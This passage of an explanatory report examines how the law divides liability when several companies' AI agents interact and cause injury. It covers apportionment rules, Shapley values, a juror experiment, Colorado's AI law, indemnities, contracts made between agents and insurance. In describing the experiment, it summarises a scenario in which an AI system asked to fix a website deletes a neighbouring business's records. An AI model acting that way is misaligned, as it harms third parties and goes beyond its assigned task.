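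Where a court can split the harm itself, it does that first. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee with a leg weakened by polio fell on the bank's forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled with her for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) explains how the English Court of Appeal divided the sum. The fall alone accounted for £53,945, which the bank bore in full. The amputation accounted for the other £112,008, of which the bank bore 25% because its carelessness had led to her needing treatment. In total, the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

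The loss in the medicine case can't be split this way, because the patient suffered an indivisible injury, one that nobody can separate into parts caused by different defendants. A jury would instead give each company a percentage of fault for the whole injury. Suppose the jury learns that A had known for a year that its agent never reconsiders delivery after a substitution. It puts A's fault at 50%, B's at 30% and C's at 20%, and finds nobody else at fault, but C is insolvent.

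### What the patient collects

Under several liability, each company owes the patient only its own share. She gets $300,000 from A and $180,000 from B but loses C's $120,000, so she receives $480,000 in total.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $600,000 from either A or B. A company that pays more than its share can then claim contribution from the others. If A pays everything, it can recover $180,000 from B but nothing from C, so without a further rule A would end up paying $420,000. If the patient collected from B instead, A and B would each end up paying $300,000, so her choice of defendant would determine who bore C's share.

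Courts and legislatures usually avoid this by dividing the insolvent company's share in proportion to the others' fault. A is 50% at fault and B is 30%, so A bears 50/80 of the award, or $375,000, and B bears 30/80, or $225,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this method much more common in US law than an equal split. It cites a 1983 California appeal, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the loss.

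Some states compromise by making a company jointly liable only if its fault reaches a threshold. In Iowa the threshold is 50%, according to Iowa Code's *Joint and several liability* (2026). Texas generally requires more than 50%, which in whole percentages means 51%. A's fault is exactly 50%, so the two thresholds lead to different results:

| Rule | Patient receives | A bears | B bears |
|---|---|---|---|
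| Several liability | $480,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with C's share reallocated | $600,000 | $375,000 | $225,000 |
| Joint liability at 50% or more | $600,000 | $420,000 | $180,000 |
| Joint liability at 51% or more | $480,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 |

The 50% row assumes that the whole award is for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, because Iowa's joint liability covers only those losses. If $200,000 of the award were for pain and suffering, the patient would lose C's 20% of that part and receive $560,000.

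Under a threshold rule, one percentage point of fault can decide whether a company owes the full award or only its share. If a Texas jury put A's fault at 51% and B's at 29%, A would owe the patient the full award. Even with a complete log, a jury could not determine whether A's fault was 50% or 51%. Legislatures have also chosen very different thresholds. House Research Organization's *SB 28*, an analysis of a 1995 Texas bill, describes the state's earlier rule, under which a defendant more than 20% responsible could owe the full award. Under that rule, the patient could have collected the full award from A or B.

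The type of claim can matter as much as the state. Under Michigan's *MCL 600.6304*, if a lawsuit includes a medical malpractice claim against certain providers and the claimant was not at fault, every defendant is jointly liable, even those that are not medical providers. The patient might therefore be able to collect the whole award from a software company by adding a malpractice claim against the clinic.

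Several liability also gives defendants a reason to blame companies that are not in court. White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020), a survey of state rules, notes that Indiana juries assign fault to non-parties too. If A and B persuaded a jury there that an unidentified agent's builder was 10% at fault, the patient would lose $60,000 because she could not collect it from anyone. Agent identifiers are therefore more useful to her in states with several liability.

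### Shares of fault and shares of causation

A party's percentage of fault reflects both how it behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the damage. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, the jury must consider both, as the court explains in *Department of Transportation v Thrasher*. A's 50% reflects that it knew about a weakness and left it in place, so it doesn't necessarily mean that A's agent caused half the damage.

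The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures causal contribution alone. The calculation adds the companies' choices one at a time, records how much each raises the expected damage, and averages the results over every possible order. In symbols, company *i* pays

Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not include *i*, s is the number of companies in S, n is the total number of companies, and v(S) is the expected damage if only the companies in S act as they did.

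An investigator could estimate the values of v by replaying the incident with the original agents of the companies in S and stricter reference agents in the other positions. Suppose the results are less clear-cut than those of the original replacement test. The medicine spoils in 10% of runs that keep only B's original agent or only A's and B's, in 60% of runs that keep only B's and C's, and in 100% of runs that keep all three. It never spoils with any other combination.

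| Order in which the choices are added | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 points | 10 | 90 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **13.3** | **48.3** | **38.3** |
| **Share of $600,000** | **$80,000** | **$290,000** | **$230,000** |

A's share falls from $300,000 to $80,000 because its choice matters only when B's and C's are already in place, which happens in two of the six orders. B's share rises from $180,000 to $290,000 because nothing spoils without B's choice.

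Ferey and Dehez suggest a way to check any division of a loss. A company, or a group of companies, should pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage it added to what the others would have caused. In this example, A raised the chance of spoilage from 60% to 100%, so it should pay no more than 40% of the award, or $240,000. The jury's 50% exceeds that limit, and reallocating C's share raises A's share further. Within the limits, a judge can still weight companies by how careless they were. Ferey and Dehez argue that the Court of Appeal did this in *Webb* when it split the cost of the amputation 25:75 instead of equally.

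### Why courts do not use the Shapley value

Support for the method comes mainly from economists and computer scientists. Ferey and Dehez defend it as the only rule with three properties: the shares add up to the loss, companies that contribute equally pay equally, and a company's share depends only on its own contributions. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses it to divide a group's blame, and suggests that blame is likely to matter when a defendant that has paid the victim seeks contribution from the others. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) proposes weights that match a Shapley value but are quick to calculate even for large networks.

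Courts do not calculate Shapley values, although Ferey and Dehez argue that the Restatement's method, which divides harm first by causation and then by responsibility, follows the same logic. One obstacle is that the calculation needs evidence about every group the companies can form. Three companies can form seven groups, six can form 63 and ten can form 1,023. At 100 replays per group, a case with ten companies would need over 100,000 replays, and the companies could dispute the choice of reference agent in each one.

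The method is also least informative when the harm most clearly comes from the agents' interaction. If a stricter agent in any position would have saved the medicine, as in the original test, all three contributions were equally necessary and each company pays $200,000, the same as if the court had divided the loss by three.

The companies may even dispute how many contributors there were. Suppose C supplied both the courier's agent and the software that removed the note, and a precaution in either would have saved the medicine. If the two programs count as two contributors among four, C pays two quarters of the loss, or $300,000. If they count as one among three, C pays $200,000, so it has a reason to argue that they are a single product.

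Most importantly, the Shapley value measures causal contribution, not fault. Ferey and Dehez use it to divide a loss among parties that are already liable, so it cannot show that A was careless. It would be more useful as a check on a jury's percentages when the incident is easy to replay, or as a formula that companies agree to in advance.

### When jurors blame the AI

Jurors may want to blame the AI itself, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an experiment reported in November 2026. Each of the 199 US participants read two of four short scenarios, each about a victim who lost $100,000. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and the system deletes a neighbouring shop's records from a server the two businesses share.

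Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that developed and deployed the AI, and the AI system. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both scenarios, 69 (36%) had given the AI some fault at least once. The AI received some fault in 97 of the 389 usable judgments.

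Three participants who began with identical percentages show how differently people reassigned the AI's share:

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved blame onto the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

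In 71 of the 97 judgments (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both instead of the company. This figure counts every such shift as "blame leakage", even when participants simply raised everyone's share in proportion. Measured against proportional scaling, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%): to the victim in 10, to the user in 13 and to both in 3. The lower figure is the better guide to whether jurors favour the company. Some of the movement may reflect second thoughts, because the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers with the AI still on the list.

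In the last phase, the researchers taught some participants a rule with a sharp threshold and showed everyone how their percentages translated into money. Of 258 judgments made under such a rule, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but across all four rules, the chance of a result on the victim's side of the threshold rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would owe everything, by assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe, though the scenario didn't mention such a promise.

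Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make companies and users that fail to take reasonable care jointly and severally liable for harm from generative AI. They see little risk that jurors would invent fault to help victims, but the evidence for this is thin. The participants were online workers with at least a bachelor's degree who judged one-paragraph stories alone, while real jurors hear evidence and deliberate. Many participants' initial judgments of blame were also too far from a threshold for a small change to matter. Joint liability would not have helped in the 23 judgments where blame moved only to the victim, because it protects victims against a defendant's insolvency, not against a finding that they were at fault.

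The patient in the medicine case did nothing wrong, so jurors would probably be more inclined to shift an agent's blame to the clinic that used it. If they did shift 10% to the patient, she would lose $60,000 in most states. She would recover nothing in a state such as Maryland, which bars claimants who were at all at fault. The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* bars a claimant only if she was more than 50% responsible.

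### Colorado's rule on relative fault

Colorado has written a rule on shared fault into a law about AI. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, SB 26-189, in May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI act, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending, housing, insurance, education and health care. According to Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), its liability section applies only to claims of unlawful discrimination under state law. In such a claim:

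- **Relative fault:** The court divides fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault for the violation.
- **No new joint liability:** The section creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. It also does not let a court assign part of the liability to the claimant unless existing law allows that.
- **Intended use:** A developer is liable only to the extent that its system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way that the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A deployer remains liable for its own acts, including unintended uses.
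- **Void indemnities:** A developer or deployer cannot use a contract between them to make the other cover its liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. A developer can still rely on an indemnity for a use that it did not intend, provided it gave the deployer the documentation that the law requires. Companies can also still claim on their insurance.

The law gives individuals no new right to sue, so a claimant must sue under existing discrimination law. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law's other duties, such as telling people that an automated system influenced a decision. A company that complies with those duties can still be liable for discrimination.

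Suppose an employer's recruitment agent consults a screening agent and a testing agent from two other companies, and together they reject disabled applicants. If a court awarded $100,000 to one of them, it might put the employer's fault at 40%, the screening company's at 35% and the testing company's at 25%. If the testing company were insolvent, the applicant would lose $25,000 unless existing Colorado law made the other two companies jointly liable.

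The definition of a developer also creates a problem when agents choose their own partners, because it excludes a company if someone else integrates its component into a covered system without the company's actual knowledge. If the recruitment agent found the testing agent by itself during the task, the testing company could argue that it did not know about the integration and so was not a developer. The relative-fault rule could therefore fail to cover the companies that are hardest to reach by contract.

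SB 26-189 would not apply to the medicine case, which involves no discrimination, but its ban on indemnities is still a useful model. The ban prevents a powerful developer from using its standard terms to pass its share of the fault to a small deployer.

### Default rules for agents that met without a contract

Companies can agree by contract in advance how to share a loss. If their agents first interact during a task and no contract exists, the law has to supply a default rule. Srinivasan suggests three: joint and several liability, proportional fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. A legislature could also set up a compensation fund.

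To apply the presumption to the medicine case, suppose the clinic's agent, which A built, had been an orchestrating agent and had chosen the pharmacy's and the courier's agents.

| Default rule | Patient's compensation if C is insolvent | Incentive to take care | What the patient has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $600,000 | Gives solvent companies a reason to avoid partners that cannot pay | That one solvent company is liable |
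| Proportional shares | $480,000 | Makes each company consider only its own share | That each company she wants to collect from is liable |
| Presumption against the orchestrating agent's builder | $600,000, if A can pay and cannot rebut the presumption | Gives A a reason to vet the agents that its agent selects | That A's agent chose the others and the combination injured her |
| Compensation fund | $600,000, if the fund covers losses in full | Weak, unless careless companies pay more | That the combination injured her |

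Joint and several liability works best for a patient who can prove her case against one solvent company. She needs evidence only about that company's fault, and the companies can argue about their shares among themselves. The House Research Organization gives this as the reason for the rule, under which a defendant pays the claimant in full and then has the burden of pursuing the others. This makes sense in the medicine case because A, B and C know far more about their agents than the patient does.

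The main objection to joint and several liability is that a company with 1% of the fault could have to pay everything. This objection is stronger when the claimant is a business that could have chosen its partners or bought insurance than when the claimant is a patient who had no say in which agents handled her medicine. Proportional shares are therefore easier to defend for purely commercial losses.

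**Incentives.** If all three companies are solvent, joint and several liability and proportional shares give them the same incentives, because contribution claims bring each company back to its own share. Neither rule necessarily leads anyone to take a worthwhile precaution. Suppose the interaction again causes an expected loss of 12 cents per order, and the companies always split losses 50:30:20. Any one of three precautions would prevent the injury:

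| Company | Precaution | Cost per order | Saving to the company per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same-day delivery | $8.00 | 6 cents |
| B | Required acknowledgement | 5 cents | 3.6 cents |
| C | Reading notes | 9 cents | 2.4 cents |

No company acts, although B could prevent a 12-cent loss for 5 cents. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this problem is general. When a team's members divide a joint result exactly among themselves, and nobody can observe what each member did, no division gives every member the right incentive. Each member bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit.

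One solution is to charge every company the full loss. B would then spend 5 cents to avoid an expected cost of 12 cents. But A, B and C would together pay $1.8 million for a $600,000 injury, and the extra $1.2 million would have to go to someone other than the patient, such as the state. Ferey and Dehez point out that efficient incentives can require payments above the actual damage, and that people may consider this unfair because companies would pay for more harm than they caused.

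Negligence law reduces the problem by making shares depend on conduct. If the court can see that B left out a 5-cent check and that the others acted reasonably, B pays the whole $600,000 and so has good reason to add the check. Execution logs let a court see what each company did, so they improve incentives as well as proof. Incentives also depend on the test for causation. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) examines cases where either of two careless acts would have caused the harm alone. Under a strict but-for test, each company might skip its precaution because it expects the other to do the same, which would excuse both. Treating both acts as causes can remove this incentive.

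**The cheapest avoider.** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. In this example that is B, and making B bear the whole loss would lead it to run the 5-cent check. For this to work, a court has to know what all the precautions cost, and the companies have to be able to predict the court's decision before anyone is hurt.

Presuming that the orchestrating agent's builder is liable avoids an inquiry into which company could have prevented the harm most cheaply, by assuming it was that builder. The assumption is often reasonable, because the builder could program its agent to choose only couriers that acknowledge storage instructions, or only agents whose owners carry insurance. But the builder cannot inspect the other companies' agents, and sometimes the cheapest fix is a change to one of them. The presumption should therefore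 be rebuttable, for instance by a log showing that the courier's agent had confirmed the cold-storage instruction and then ignored it.

A legislature would also have to decide what "primary responsibility" means. It could mean that A pays first and can then claim contribution from B and C, which mainly protects the patient. It could also mean that A bears the final loss, but this is the worse version because it gives B and C little reason to make their agents safer. Even the better version does nothing when agents form a chain and none of them is in charge. In the original medicine case, the clinic's agent chose the pharmacy's agent, which chose the courier's, so all the companies could deny having built the orchestrating agent.

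*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) draws on company law to get around this. A firm is liable as a single entity for what its employees do together, and the law could create a similar entity for groups of agents. The analogy is weak for agents that meet only once. A firm has assets, managers and an address, while the three agents in the medicine case shared only an order. The idea would suit a permanent marketplace better, since its operator could collect deposits from members and pay victims out of them.

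A compensation fund is the only one of these defaults that would pay the patient if every company had been careful and no product was defective. It would also help when nobody can find a defendant. *Operational Agency* warns that on platforms where thousands of agents learn from one another, it may be impossible to trace a harmful act to any one person's choices. The United States already pays for some vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. The expected loss is 12 cents per order, so a 12-cent levy on each order would cover the injuries but not the fund's running costs.

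A flat levy would charge B the same whether or not it required acknowledgements. The fund could correct this by raising the levy on agents with poor records and by suing careless companies after paying the patient, but it would then need much of the evidence of fault that she did not have to find. It would also need a way to reject claims for injuries unrelated to agents, so even a no-fault fund would depend on reliable records of the handoffs.

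## Shifting the loss by contract and insurance

Companies can largely decide by contract, before anyone is hurt, which of them will bear a loss. The contract leaves the patient's claim intact, but an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's loss, can move the cost from the company that pays her to another company.

### How an indemnity works

Suppose company C sold the courier's agent with this promise:

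> C will defend the courier firm against any outsider's claim that a defect in the agent caused an injury, and will pay any resulting judgment, up to $100,000. C owes nothing if the claim arises from combining the agent with another company's software, or if the firm does not tell C about the claim promptly.

Once an outsider claims that a defect caused an injury, C has to hire and pay for the courier firm's lawyers, even if the claim later fails. This duty to defend can be worth as much as the indemnity payment. In return, the company giving the indemnity usually controls the defence, which is awkward in a case about several agents. C's best argument is that the courier firm's own software removed the storage note, but lawyers whom C has hired to defend the firm can hardly argue that.

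The exclusion for combinations could defeat the whole promise, since an agent that takes orders from other companies' agents always works in combination with their software. The notice condition gives C time to save evidence and prepare a defence. If the cap includes legal costs, a defence costing $100,000 would leave nothing for the judgment.

### Following $600,000 down a chain of contracts

Suppose a court orders the pharmacy to pay the patient the full $600,000. The courier firm has promised uncapped cover to the pharmacy for injuries caused by goods spoiled in transit. C accepts that its own capped indemnity applies. The developer of C's model has promised to cover only intellectual property claims.

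| Company | Pays | Recovers | Is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | $600,000 to the patient | $600,000 from the courier firm | $0 |
| Courier firm | $600,000 to the pharmacy | $100,000 from C | $500,000 |
| C | $100,000 to the courier firm | $0 from the model developer | $100,000 |

The courier firm bears five-sixths of the loss because it gave an uncapped promise to cover losses but received only a capped one. If it becomes insolvent after paying only $200,000, the pharmacy bears the remaining $400,000.

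C's cap limits only what the courier firm can claim. The patient could sue C directly for the full amount if she can prove that C was careless or its agent defective. The pharmacy has no contract with C either, so it might seek a contribution above $100,000. C could require the courier firm to reimburse it for such claims. Some laws restrict these arrangements. Colorado bans certain indemnities in discrimination cases, and under EU law contract terms cannot limit an injured person's product liability claim.

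### What the large providers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish indemnities that cover business customers against intellectual property claims, such as a claim that a model's output copies someone's work. These indemnities would not cover a patient's injury.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require it to defend paying customers against such claims, except to the extent that they arise from combining its services with technology or content from others. Anthropic provides the services "as is", with no warranty about other companies' products or interfaces. Outside the indemnity, each side's liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence or a defective product. If company B had paid Anthropic $40,000 in that period for the model behind the pharmacy's agent, it could recover at most $40,000 of a $600,000 loss. It might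 recover less, because the terms also exclude consequential losses.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a broader exclusion than Anthropic's. The indemnity for a model's output does not apply if someone used the output in combination with products or services from outside OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's terms remove cover only to the extent that the combination gave rise to the claim. OpenAI's exclusion could therefore remove all cover when agents from different companies work in a chain, because each agent passes its output to the next.

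A contract can also require the customer to indemnify the provider. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement required customers to cover OpenAI for claims related to the applications they built. If the patient had sued OpenAI over an agent that B built under that agreement, B would have owed OpenAI its legal costs and any damages. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *OpenAI Business Terms* that a new version took effect on 1 January 2026 and keeps the intellectual property indemnity and a cap of 12 months' spending.

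Google Cloud covers intellectual property claims about both its training data and its models' output. In an April 2026 list, since replaced, Google Cloud (2026) extended its AI indemnities to several services on its agent platform.

The providers also make users responsible for what agents do. OpenAI's November terms make users responsible for their agents' actions, messages and purchases, and for supervising those agents appropriately. Users are "solely responsible" for what they do through connected apps, and OpenAI advises them to use other companies' agents only if they know and trust them. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise make the user responsible for actions the service takes.

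Companies that let others connect to their services also protect themselves by contract. ConductAtlas quotes an Instacart clause under which customers who connect another company's automated system to the grocery service do so at their own risk. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap the company's total liability to merchants at $1,000.

There is a fair case for these limits, because a model provider cannot foresee how its customers' agents will interact with other companies' agents, and a customer paying $40,000 a year has not paid for unlimited cover. Large customers may also negotiate better terms than the published ones. But making the user responsible for supervision does little to prevent an interaction harm. Someone at the pharmacy who read every message its agent sent would have seen an accurate storage note.

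### Terms that would cover an interaction harm

Most commercial promises depend on somebody having failed. In the medicine case, the usual triggers would work as follows:

| The promise covers | Result in the medicine case |
|---|---|
| Breach of the specification | Nothing is due, because all three agents met their specifications |
| Defects | Payment depends on proving that a particular agent was defective |
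| Negligence | Payment depends on proving that a particular company was careless |
| Any claim arising from use of the agent | The promise applies, but if A, B and C have all given it, they may argue about who pays first |

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement shows the difficulty with the first row. In it, OpenAI warranted that its services would materially match their documentation, but an agent can match its documentation and still contribute to harm that arises from its interaction with other agents.

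Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require contracts with agent suppliers to address security, logging, incident notification and liability. That is a sensible list, but the liability term also has to work when nobody is at fault. In plain words, A, B, C and their customers could agree to the following:

1. **Shared logging.** Each company records every handoff, including the input that its agent actually used, and keeps the record for three years. After an incident, it gives the others the relevant entries within five working days.
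2. **Incident notice.** A company that suspects an agent has contributed to an injury tells the others within 48 hours. All of them then stop deleting records and keep a copy of the software as it was.
3. **Tested partners.** For orders that could injure someone, an agent deals only with agents that have passed joint tests with it. The tests include missing fields, unread notes and late replies, and the companies repeat them after any major update. A company whose agent goes outside the list bears any resulting loss itself.
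4. **A fixed split.** If nobody has established fault or a defect within 90 days of the notice, A pays 20% of the injured person's loss, B 40% and C 40%. The companies adjust the shares if a court or an agreed expert later finds one of them at fault. No other cap in their contracts applies to these payments.

On a $600,000 loss, A would pay $120,000, and B and C $240,000 each. If the fourth term only divided "liability to the injured person", the patient would get nothing under it when no company is liable. The companies therefore have to promise to pay her loss. They should also state that she can enforce the promise herself, which US and English law both allow.

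Companies may hesitate to promise money that the law would not make them pay, but a fixed split gives them a predictable cost and avoids a long dispute over three sets of logs. It also weakens each company's incentive to take precautions. The joint tests and the adjustment for fault restore some of that incentive, so adopting the split without them would be a mistake.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published official guidance on how organisations should share responsibility for agents. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that following the guidance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

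In its January text, IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, tells organisations to clarify each party's obligations in their contracts, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If a contract leaves gaps, IMDA says the organisation should reconsider whether it can accept the risk of using the agent.

IMDA revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework now distinguishes the platforms on which people build agents from the companies that build them. It advises organisations to require suppliers to disclose what their agents can do, and to ask for logs and an identity for each agent. If a supplier cannot provide these, the organisation should choose another supplier, build its own agent or limit what the agent may handle. Had the courier firm followed this advice,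 it would have asked C what its agent reads, and might have learned about the notes before carrying any medicine.

The revision also warns that interacting agents can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone cannot predict, and that such testing becomes harder when agents cross organisational boundaries. Its contract advice does not address this problem. A performance guarantee from C covers only C's agent, and the framework proposes no way to divide a loss when every supplier has met its obligations. The framework also deals mainly with an organisation and its own suppliers, but the pharmacy has no contract with C to clarify.

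### Agents that meet as strangers

Separate contracts between every pair of builders become impractical as the number of builders grows. Three builders need three agreements, but 100 builders need 4,950. When agents find each other on the open internet, their builders may never have heard of one another. The agents could exchange terms at first contact, for example through a link on an agent card, but this would only work if the law treats that exchange as a contract.

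In the United States, a contract made between AI agents would often be binding. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. The official comments say that such programs might one day learn from experience and change their own instructions, and that courts could treat them as electronic agents if so.

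The statute removes one objection to these contracts, but ordinary contract law still determines which terms are part of them. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from a machine at a car park. The owner could not rely on a notice inside the car park excluding liability for injury, because the contract was made before the driver could read it. A link to an unlimited indemnity that arrives after the courier's agent has accepted the order would probably fail for the same reason. Unusually harsh terms also need clearer notice, and courts have yet to establish what counts as clear notice to software.

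Under another provision of the Act, if two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in transmission and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. The pharmacy and the courier firm could agree, for example, that their agents will compare hashes of every order. But avoiding the effect of a faulty order does not compensate the patient, and the rule may not apply in the medicine case because the note disappeared after it had reached the courier's system.

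#### Contracts that nobody saw

The leading case on contracts between trading programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders, so the program could no longer read outside prices. As the orders ran low, the exchange automatically closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money.

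The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, when it had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The court held that the programs had made binding contracts, although nobody knew in advance that the trades would happen or at what price. Quoine pointed to a risk statement posted on its website the month before, which said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court found no term that gave Quoine that right. The customers' mistake didn't undo the trades either. They had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, and B2C2's programmer had not set the price to exploit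 someone's error.

When agents make contracts between companies with no prior relationship, the decision supports those automatic contracts but limits how far a company can abuse them. The judges considered what the programmer, or whoever ran the program, knew up to the time the contract was made. If a pharmacy discovered that couriers' agents mistakenly agree to any indemnity, and left its own agent running to collect such promises, a court could refuse to enforce them.

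The reasoning applies less easily to AI agents, which do not follow fixed rules as B2C2's program did. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) describes the dissent of Jonathan Mance, who would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised a fundamental error. That test may suit AI agents better, since it does not depend on what a programmer was thinking years earlier. But it makes automatic contracts less certain, because a court could reopen any deal that looks strange enough.

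#### Whom the contract binds

Even if two agents form a valid contract when they first interact, it might not bind the companies that built them. When the pharmacy's agent and the courier's agent exchange terms, they do so for the pharmacy and the courier firm. Building the software does not by itself make B and C parties to the contract. For that, each builder would have to authorise the agents it supplies to accept certain terms on its behalf too.

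Letting an agent accept any terms another agent proposes is risky. A safer method is to publish a few standard sets of terms, each with a version number and a hash of its text, and let the agent accept only those. If an order came with other terms, the agent would refuse it or ask a person. The four terms above could form one such set, but companies with no previous dealings will not have tested their agents together, so certificates from a shared testing laboratory could replace joint tests. Someone other than the two agents would have to write the terms, run the laboratory and expel companies that do not pay.

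### What ordinary insurance covers

Insurance can pay when a cap or an insolvency leaves a company with a loss it cannot afford. A liability policy covers what the policyholder legally owes to others and usually the cost of defending a claim. Like most indemnities, it therefore provides nothing for the patient if neither fault nor a defect is found, even though C's insurer pays C's lawyers.

C could also buy both general liability insurance and technology errors-and-omissions insurance and still be uninsured for the patient's claim. General liability insurance covers bodily injury but often excludes a technology company's professional services, while technology errors-and-omissions insurance covers faulty services but often excludes bodily injury.

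A fixed split can also leave a gap in a company's insurance, because general liability policies commonly exclude liability that a company has only because it signed a contract. Policies usually make an exception for an agreement to take over someone else's liability for an injury, but that exception probably doesn't cover a promise to pay when nobody is legally liable. The companies should get their insurers' written consent before they sign.

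Many policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI risk, which insurers call "silent" cover. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, cites a report that puts more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure in such policies. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

### Exclusions and new cover

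Some insurers are starting to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. If C's policy contained it, the insurer could refuse to cover the patient's claim because the courier's agent runs on a generative model. C might reply that ordinary software removed the note. The same log entry could then determine both who is liable and whether any insurer pays.

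The law professor Anat Lior, who also advises an insurer, told Douglas that she does not expect exclusions to develop as they did for cyber insurance, because AI is a general-purpose technology. She thinks insurers could adapt their existing policies, but expects them to move slowly until a large loss forces them to act. Her reasoning is a good argument against broad exclusions, since they would leave a pharmacy that uses AI in every order with little cover. Some insurers still want the option of using such exclusions, as Verisk's forms show.

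Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. This suits a chatbot whose answers deteriorate but is poorly suited to the medicine case, where all three agents performed as they had in their tests. A policy for interaction harms would need to be triggered by an event, such as an injury following a handoff between insured agents.

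Certification is becoming part of this market. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents, combines audits against that standard with insurance. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that developers have a financial reason to meet safety standards and obtain certificates if their premiums depend on them. An insurer can also demand logs and test reports that an injured patient would have to go to court to get. But testing an agent alone misses harms that arise when agents interact, so insurers should make tests with other companies' agents a condition of cover.

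Two older kinds of insurance avoid disputes about fault. On large building projects, a single policy often covers the owner and all the contractors, which leaves insurers less to argue about after an accident. The operator of an ordering platform could buy similar cover for every business whose agents use it. Or the pharmacy could buy accident cover for the patient that pays whatever the cause. At the injury rate assumed earlier, the expected cost is 12 cents per order, before the insurer's expenses and profit. An agent could buy this cover with each order. In an English case discussed in *Quoine*, insurers were bound by policies that software had issued without their immediate knowledge.

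### When one model's failure reaches many policyholders

Insurers can predict their costs when losses are independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $600,000 claim. It expects 100 claims costing $60 million, and if the claims are independent it will rarely see more than about 130.

Now suppose 4,000 of those businesses use agents that run on the same model, and an update to the model leads to an injury at one in ten of them. The insurer faces 400 claims at once, totaling $240 million, as many as it would expect in four years. Weil and colleagues warned in 2024 that failures could be linked in this way if only a few companies develop the leading models, because many applications would depend on each model.

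The risk is harder to see when harm comes from agents interacting. An update might lead thousands of pharmacies' agents to put storage instructions in notes instead of fields. Each agent could still pass its own tests, and the medicines would spoil only where a courier's agent ignored notes. An insurer that checked each policyholder separately would miss the problem.

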